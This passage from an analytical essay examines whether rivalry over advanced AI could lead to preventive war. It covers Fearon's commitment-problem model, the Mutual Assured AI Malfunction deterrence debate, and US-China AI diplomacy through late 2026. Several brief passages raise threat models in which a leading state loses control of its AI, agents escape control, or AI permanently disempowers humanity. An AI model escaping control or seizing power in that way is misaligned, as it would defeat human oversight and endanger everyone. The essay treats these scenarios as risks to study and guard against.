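1 + r × [(p − d)/(1 − r) − c].

The state attacks if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

r × d/(1 − r) > (1 − p) + (1 − r) × c.

The left side is what the state will lose in later years because of the decline. On the right, 1 − *p* is the most the rival can concede this year beyond what the state could expect from war. The last term is small because a damaging war also weakens the state's bargaining position later.

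With *p* at 0.5, *r* at 0.9 and *c* at 1, attacking is worth 4 to the state. If its chance of winning is about to fall by 20 percentage points, peace is worth at most 2.8, so it attacks. If the chance will fall by only 5 points, peace can be worth 4.15, so the two sides can make a deal. The state attacks when the fall is larger than about 6.7 points.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In the example, the state would not attack if the 20-point fall took four years at 5 points a year, because its rival could compensate it as it declined.

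A leader may therefore gain from slowing down. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its own strength, since doing so may avert an attack. A verified cap on AI training could serve this purpose by restricting what the leader can do. A worried rival can check such a restriction more easily than a promise about how the leader will behave once it is dominant.

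### Nuclear retaliation and other omissions

The formula leaves out nuclear retaliation, which we can represent roughly by raising *c*. With the same *p* and *r*, attacking is worth 5 − *c*, while even the worst possible peace gives the state everything for one year, which is worth 1. The state therefore never attacks if *c* is above 4, or four years' worth of everything in dispute. In a nuclear exchange, *c* would probably be far higher than that.

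Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a share *D* of the benefits. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when *d* exceeds *D*/(1 − *D*).

| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5.3 points |
| 10% | More than 11.1 points |
| 25% | More than 33.3 points |
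| 50% | No fall is large enough |

Both versions suggest that nuclear weapons should prevent such attacks, but they assume that the worst peace is worth zero to a state. A government may consider subjugation much worse than that. If it valued life under a dominant rival at −20 from next year on, peace would be worth −17 in the first version, and the state would attack if the damage from war were less than 22. Nuclear deterrence is therefore weakest against a government that thinks it will soon lose everything even if it doesn't attack.

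The formula also assumes that both sides know the odds and that the only choices are peace and all-out war. A real government could try sabotage, which might bring it smaller losses than war but would probably only delay the rival. The formula leaves out the danger that the leading state loses control of its AI, which would give the trailing state a reason to intervene even if it trusted the leading state's intentions.

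### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

If a government has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and believes this would threaten its interests, it faces what some researchers call the rival AI deployment problem. It can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten the rival.

Great powers have sometimes let a rival catch up rather than attack. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Fear of losing a decisive advantage therefore does not always lead to a preventive attack.

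An agreement could require proof that the system is safe and specify what its owner may use it for. Rivals might easily accept medical research, but they would find it harder to accept physics research that could lead to new weapons, or the use of AI to prevent global catastrophes if that required surveillance inside other countries. Promises about use are also the most vulnerable to the commitment problem.

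*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it break its earlier treaties without consequence. Its rivals would much rather have a guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other governments alone than risk nuclear war. One suggestion is to build the guarantee into the AI, so that it refuses to help its owner overpower other countries. Rivals would then have to verify how the AI would behave under pressure and confirm that nobody could retrain it.

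States can coerce others through sanctions, covert operations or military threats, and Iran has faced all three over its nuclear program. It accepted limits in 2015 partly because of sanctions, while the Stuxnet sabotage only delayed its enrichment work. The comparison with AI is limited, because Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. A trailing state that tried to coerce the AI leader would be threatening a stronger country, possibly one with nuclear weapons.

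In a 2025 scenario study, Amadori and colleagues explore what superpowers would do if nobody coordinated to prevent dangerous AI. They assume that once AI automates AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If that research is predictable, or rivals can observe it closely, a lagging state will at some point be able to see that waiting means total defeat. It is then likely to attack the leader's program, starting a highly destructive war. If nobody stops the leader, it may dominate every other state or lose control of its AI, which could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

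In terms of the formula, the laggard knows that *d* is enormous and that no concession can make up for it. The scenarios depend heavily on the assumption that access to AI outweighs every other source of power. The study finds the future harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research. Because it assumes that states don't coordinate, it can't show that an agreement would fail.

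### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could prevent such a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that a major power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. If every power expected such sabotage, none would try for a monopoly. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

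MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A state acts before its rival's project succeeds, whereas Cold War deterrence relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that retaliation would be reliable or that victims could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use the difference in timing to reply that the fear of losing a project can deter a government even if it would never find out who had sabotaged it.

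Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), later examined the argument in more detail. He considers a case in which the United States leads and China is behind, and estimates three probabilities:

- a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, delays the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attack;
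- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. They also give a 17% chance that China sets back the American program and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which would be the most dangerous outcome. The probabilities are one analyst's judgments, and modest changes to them make a large difference. If each were 80%, the chance that MAIM works would be 51%.

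### Would the trailing state see ruin coming?

Whether a lead in AI would be decisive is disputed, and MAIM depends on what the trailing government believes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Michael Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regarded the competition as gradual and cared about how widely firms used AI as well as who had the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single advance would make a rival desperate.

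Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates "intelligence recursion", their term for the self-accelerating AI research on which Aschenbrenner bases his forecast. They argue that governments cannot safely assume that automated research will achieve little, especially when leading AI companies are planning for it. This is a good reason for governments to prepare, but it doesn't show that Beijing would consider the danger great enough to justify an attack.

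A government considering sabotage or an attack still has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on observing a rival's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Delaney is more optimistic about spying, because he doubts that American AI projects are secure enough to keep China out. But China might not be able to tell from stolen plans how powerful the finished system would be.

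False alarms are a serious problem even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the leader is close to superintelligence. Spies detect this 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when it is not close. Only about one alarm in three would be genuine. A government that attacked at the first alarm would usually be attacking a program that posed no immediate threat.

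The critics also disagree about how much warning states would have. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, worries that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections allow months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line, the threshold that would provoke sabotage. An earlier line leaves more time to respond but forbids more work that might turn out to be harmless.

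Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that so much suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side might attack because it expected the other to attack first. Fearon, however, doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. The European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks the advantage leaves less room for a deal when governments already have other reasons to fight. A sudden advance in AI could be such a reason.

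### Could it stop the leader, and would it dare?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt because they depend on huge data centers and a fragile supply chain, and many laboratories have poor security. Mazarr disagrees about the physical targets, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both views may be right, since a single act of sabotage can succeed without destroying an entire industry.

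Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. They also warn that if AI projects become very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat will be missile attack, which would make the balance dangerously unstable. Delaney also thinks the United States might keep working in hardened underground facilities or spread the work across many sites, but he thinks this would take enough time and money to give China a chance to catch up.

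Abecassis and Iskander Rehman, one of Mazarr's co-authors, make the stronger objection that the leader loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as it would from sabotage, because either way it loses the program. Suppose the leader values superintelligence at 100 and expects a 60% chance that sabotage will stop the program, wasting an investment of 20. Continuing is still worth 28 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20), while stopping is worth nothing.

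Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the leader carries on, because protecting a project against sabotage takes resources away from research, and threats against the riskiest methods may encourage the leader to choose safer ones. But this supports a weaker claim, that threats make a race slower and perhaps safer. In the example, the leader would stop only if stopping brought it something worth more than 28. A promise that the trailing state will also stop could be worth enough. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too.

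The trailing state must also be willing to risk escalation. Suppose an attack would cut the leader's chance of dominating it from 60% to 30%, but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. The attack would be worthwhile only if nuclear war were less than three times as bad as domination. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that bombing another country's civilian AI facilities would be far outside current norms. Cyberattacks are already common, so he considers them much more likely.

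The leader could also advance in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. This example offers some support, but we don't know how many rivals wanted to attack the grid and held back for fear of nuclear retaliation. A national blackout is also easier to recognize than gradual progress in AI research.

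China could instead stay close behind the United States. If it can keep copying American advances, it may never face ruin, whereas an attack would risk it. Russia may be more tempted to attack, according to Delaney, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that countries with weak AI programs might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. The most likely attacker may therefore be a nuclear power with little prospect of catching up, rather than the country in second place.

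### What threats do to an agreement

A credible threat of sabotage makes an unrestricted race less attractive to the leader, which may lead it to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that governments won't build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that the need to keep deterrence stable would provide one. The leader would accept limits on its own program to avoid sabotage, and its rival would accept inspections to show that it was not exploiting the pause. But in Amadori and colleagues' scenarios, a clear view of the leader's progress prompts the laggard to attack. Transparency is more likely to calm a rival if it shows that the leader has stopped at an agreed limit than if it shows the leader pulling away.

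The trailing state may have trouble making its threat credible. If it proves that it can disable a data center, the leading state learns which weakness to fix. Japan had a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Japan knew its forces were stronger than Russian leaders believed, but it could not reveal how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

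Fear of attack can also make a leading state hide its program. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says a government can avert a strike in three ways. It can make an attack look unlikely to succeed by hardening or concealing its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through transparency and shared technology. Concealment undermines reassurance because inspectors can't count hidden chips.

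An attack can push a weapons program into secrecy. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start its covert weapons program, although it also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, shortly after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The threat of attack would likewise give governments a reason to build smaller and more dispersed AI data centers.

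Anyone who wants to reduce the danger faces a dilemma. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should want data centers to be remote and not too well protected, so that sabotage can succeed without killing many people. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs and that they disperse, conceal and harden their facilities, so that neither would expect an attack to work. This could make a crisis less dangerous, but dispersed and concealed facilities would be much harder to inspect under a later agreement.

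An agreement reached under threat also requires the state that made the threat to promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. The state leading in AI will hesitate to stop development, or to let inspectors map its data centers, if its rival might attack anyway. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003, partly under American and British pressure. Eight years later, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons.

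## How the United States and China have acted so far

As far as is publicly known, no government has offered the United States or China a binding limit on frontier AI, so neither has had to accept or refuse one. They have signed or rejected declarations, set up talks and defended their policies in speeches. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, so these acts are weak evidence of whether disadvantage drives a state's choices. They still show what each government objects to, and sometimes whether being ahead or behind in AI could explain the objection.

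### What they signed at AI summits

| Meeting | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety of frontier AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
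| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

None of these documents limits what a country may build. The Biden administration endorsed all four documents issued during its term, while the Trump administration has endorsed one of three. This change suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the capability gap, but the timing makes their effects hard to separate. On the day Trump took office in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The Paris summit opened three weeks after the release.

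The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement on AI in Paris. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. His remarks sound as if the United States was protecting its lead, but Britain had no lead to protect. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. The statement also promoted inclusion and environmental sustainability, which the new American administration was removing from its own policies.

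At the military summit in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document on human responsibility for AI weapons, testing, and clear chains of command. The United States and China refused. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because Russian and Chinese progress made them want to move faster. The two refusals fit his description, but they may have had other causes, such as Washington's poor relations with European governments that winter. China was not simply copying the United States, since it had declined to endorse the previous document in Seoul when the United States accepted it.

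### Why Washington rejects global governance

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. He repeated this in New Delhi, where the United States nonetheless endorsed the declaration. In the same month as the New Delhi meeting, the United States voted against the appointment of a UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only assess evidence. The United States appears to object to giving international bodies authority over AI, even when they cannot impose limits.

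President Trump referred to China more openly in his statements in the autumn of 2026. He asked American AI companies not to slow down, to keep the country ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he claimed this was China's position too. Xi was more cautious and said that AI should always remain under human control. After the visit, Trump said he did not want to "integrate" American AI development with China's, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

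In November, Trump said at a press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins", with the United States in first place and China second (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A government that believed this would see second place as a disaster and would be reluctant to stop while its rival might continue.

But American officials don't always describe their lead as about to disappear. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip technology, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A state can refuse to slow down because it expects its lead to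 grow, rather than because it fears losing it.

There are at least three other explanations for American policy:

- **Doubt about the risk.** Trump has consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to Mint. In Shenzhen in November he called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching, as VOA reports.
- **Commerce.** Trump wants data center investment to stay in the United States and said he would not let American companies build data centers overseas.
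- **Distrust of international organizations.** Trump also withdrew the United States from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, where it was not defending a technological lead. In Shenzhen, he objected to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Distrust of international organizations best explains the US votes against UN bodies, since those bodies could not have ended the US lead. Competition with China and doubt about the risk better explain Trump's request that companies keep developing AI. Neither motive rules out a direct deal with Beijing, and Trump has said the two countries could establish safeguards together.

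### Calls to slow down from the AI industry

Some of the people building the most advanced models disagree with the president. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself. Both published further essays urging more caution on 30 November, according to the Turkish technology outlet DonanımHaber's report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

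Others in the industry have made vaguer or different requests. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers would have to leave the "default path", but VOA quotes no specific limit from his essay. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went much further, demanding a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the dangers of AI that asked for protection for people who raise concerns rather than slower development.

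The chief executives' calls show that people in the leading country, the United States, disagree about the danger. Two frontier companies there appear to have a higher estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be than the president does, but he decides whether to negotiate with China. The formal models leave out this disagreement because they treat each state as a single player with a single estimate.

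Companies may also have commercial motives for their warnings. Rules written around the practices of the largest companies can burden smaller competitors, and a public warning may improve a company's reputation or persuade the government to regulate it lightly. But a company that slows down risks losing customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to take its warnings more seriously.

A Chinese official may be most suspicious of the companies' support for keeping export controls on chips. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter controls so that democracies would stay ahead of China. If the United States slowed its AI development while still denying China advanced chips, it could keep its lead. Slowing down would reduce the risk of an accident, but a trailing state could see it as a way to preserve the existing ranking.

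### China's support for the UN

China has supported international AI governance more consistently than the United States, though mainly in forms that do not restrict its own AI development. In October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), which backs discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI. The Chinese text also gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes using technological monopolies to create barriers to development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries.

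The Chinese foreign ministry repeated after the September 2026 summit that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at its annual conference in Shanghai, Asia Times (2026) reports.

A trailing state has good reasons to prefer the UN. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, so China can gather support without having the best model. But China also has commercial reasons, because partner countries are potential customers for its models and may adopt its technical standards. Supporting UN bodies also improves China's reputation when the United States rejects them. None of this requires China to stop training any model, so it doesn't show that China would accept a cap on training.

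At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China's delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but said the ban should not cover their development. Such a rule would let a country that was behind keep working on the technology until it caught up. It would also suit a country that was ahead, or one that simply wanted to look responsible without giving up much.

Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel. In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Yet Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the other two. China, at a disadvantage, agreed to discuss risk but objects to negotiating the size of arsenals. If it applied the same reasoning to AI, it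 would welcome an incident hotline but resist a limit on training until it was closer to parity.

### Do Chinese experts think limits would lock in American dominance?

Chinese officials often accuse the United States of using AI policy to stay dominant, but they usually mean export controls and exclusive groups of allies. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that some developed countries were seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' progress. He also called for humans to be able to halt AI at critical moments, so he was not arguing against restraint as such.

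China Daily's November 2026 editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* supports dialogue with Washington to prevent misuse and misjudgment, and accuses the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. It calls for "竞争有度" (competition within bounds) but does not propose a limit on capabilities.

Chinese experts have responded more directly to the American calls to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else and China should not restrict its industry unnecessarily. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market conditions should determine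 the pace of progress, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. DonanımHaber reports that he recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports.

Gong came close to saying that a slowdown would serve the Americans who proposed it. Neither he nor Gao is quoted as rejecting a verified limit that would bind both countries equally. Both also have reasons unrelated to American dominance for opposing a slowdown. Gao directs a laboratory, and many Chinese officials see AI as a source of economic growth.

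Other influential Chinese figures have favored restraint:

- Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause.
- Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024 in proposing red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.
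- Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody could safely accelerate without working brakes.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who moderated the Hong Kong forum, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, but he preferred continuous monitoring of models to a general slowdown. Chinese experts can therefore take loss of control seriously and still reject the American remedy, so it is misleading to divide them into those who believe in the risk and those who don't. It is also hard to tell how freely government advisers speak at public events, or how much they influence Chinese leaders.

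Chinese publications have some room to discuss stronger rules. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Caixin is a Chinese business magazine, but Abiri is a foreign academic, so his article is evidence of what the Chinese press can publish rather than of what Beijing wants.

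### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. On 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment.

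China made this commitment even though it was behind in AI and had suspended separate nuclear arms talks with Washington that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The commitment is only weak evidence that rivals can reach agreements, because it required little of either side. It included no inspections and did not affect who would win the AI race. The United States, Britain and France had already promised the same thing in 2022, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to keep a machine from launching their weapons. Biden, with two months left in office, also wanted results from his last meeting with Xi.

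### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

China confirmed in May 2026, after Trump's visit, that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, found the summit between Trump and Xi almost fruitless on science and technology.

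Chinese state media and commentators later claimed that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after the Shanghai conference in July. Beijing had confirmed the dialogue two months before the conference, so the dates do not support the claim that the conference prompted the talks. A more general American fear of China's progress could still have contributed to Washington's decision.

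The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, also led the AI discussion. China's commerce ministry reported the session in a statement that also described progress on tariffs and investment (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Because of the September session, both governments called the November meeting the next exchange, although some news reports called it the first.

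After Xi's visit to the White House, the two governments published almost identical commitments under different names. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a China-US AI Dialogue with the same purpose and another exchange in November. Both governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

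The Trump administration said the leaders had agreed to replace the word "artificial" with "super". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American term and that further discussion could build consensus, according to Lianhe Zaobao. China kept using its own term, so the two countries had not fully agreed even on the name.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would have to include. Bessent suggested that future talks could cover autonomous agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Either country could face these dangers without the other gaining an advantage. The two countries can therefore keep racing while they use the channel, and a state can want it whether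 it is ahead or behind.

The timing of the agreement to hold another AI dialogue may have more to do with trade than with AI. China's commerce ministry described the consensus on AI as an outcome of the economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Those talks also produced more favorable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and both leaders wanted a successful state visit. But shared concern about misuse, rather than trade, probably explains why the two countries included AI at all.

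### What happened in November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

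Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military operations.

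Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is much less certain. It comes from a television interview given by one side, and according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, an army could leave thousands of later decisions to software.

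Nine months earlier, both governments had refused to endorse the A Coruña document, which also called for human responsibility. The Shenzhen understanding may have been easier to accept because it has no published text and involves no other countries. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the understanding provides little evidence about whether either state would accept a limit that did affect competition.

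Domestic politics may also explain the warmth in Shenzhen. Trump's party had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and an agricultural deal with China could help him in farming states, according to George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chen thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. But Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

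The promised second round of the AI dialogue was a separate meeting. In Taiwan, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it in their trade consultations. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have announced any result.

### Is China close enough to believe it can catch up?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. His view fits the race example in which a trailing state that expects to catch up refuses a pause that would preserve its rival's lead. It also fits Gao's insistence on development and Bessent's statement that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under license, because it was trying to build its own. A government that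 expected to stay behind would have less reason to turn down good chips now in the hope of becoming self-sufficient later.

However, China might also avoid the H200 because it distrusts American suppliers or expects Washington to cut it off again. Hope of catching up is only one possible reason for refusing limits, and Chinese officials may instead doubt that the danger is large enough to justify them or that the United States would comply. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If Beijing agrees with him, it could reject American terms even if it doesn't expect to win the race.

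McGuire's argument could also be taken to mean that the United States should widen its lead before negotiating. The formal models differ on whether a trailing state becomes more cautious as it falls further behind. China's nuclear policy is grounds for doubting that it does, since China treats its distance behind the leading nuclear powers as a reason to stay out of negotiations. The comparison is imperfect because second-best AI may not protect a state as a small nuclear arsenal does. But it suggests that China could reject limits on AI as unfair when it is far behind, and still reject them when it is close because it hopes to win.

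If the United States offered China an equal cap along with access to advanced chips, China's response would help distinguish between these explanations. China could then reach parity without a race, so a refusal would be stronger evidence that it hoped to win or doubted the danger. The United States has instead invited China to talk while tightening controls on chips, and China can object to those controls without revealing whether it would accept a limit on itself.

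## What middle powers can do when they cannot lead

China may refuse a cap on AI because it hopes to overtake the United States. Germany, Japan and Brazil have little hope of doing so. Suppose a middle power would gain 20 units of benefit from advanced AI, whoever builds it, if there is no catastrophe. In the first race example, the risk of catastrophe was 40% in a race and 10% under a pause, so the middle power can expect 12 units if the superpowers race and 18 if they pause. Joining the race would not raise its share, because it could not spend enough to become the likely winner.

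Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven AI "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centers. In 2024, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13, according to ECFR's *Capability club*.

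A middle power's restraint changes little either, since the superpowers can race without it. To influence them, it has to offer or withhold something they want, such as chips, machinery, energy, customers or votes in international bodies. A middle power may also want a pause less than the example suggests, if it doubts the danger or needs cheap AI for growth.

### Betting on a superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) describes a strategy called the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that its patron wins the race to superintelligence. The strategy succeeds only if the patron finishes first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war along the way and then respects its ally's sovereignty, which nobody could force it to do. If the chances of these were 60%, 85%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier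 steps had gone well, the strategy would succeed 29% of the time. Better than even odds would require about 84% at every step. The ally can make its patron more likely to finish first by supplying it with chips, but this also speeds up the race and may make loss of control and war more likely.

The percentages are invented, and the bet is this bad only if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. If AI progress is slower or easier to copy, aligning with a stronger state is more like an ordinary alliance, in which the weaker partner keeps some bargaining power.

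The United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the United States from a strong position. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build giant AI data centers, and gained access to advanced models in return for capital and energy. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers it a valued partner rather than a vassal, but warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

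In June 2026, America's partners saw how quickly they could lose access to US AI models. A US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Whether a middle power has to choose a patron depends on how the superpowers treat AI. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), it must choose if both superpowers share their best models only with trusted partners. If they sell AI as they would oil, a country with something to export can buy from both. Cheap Chinese open-weight models have so far let many countries postpone the choice. But Beijing is weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models, according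 to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

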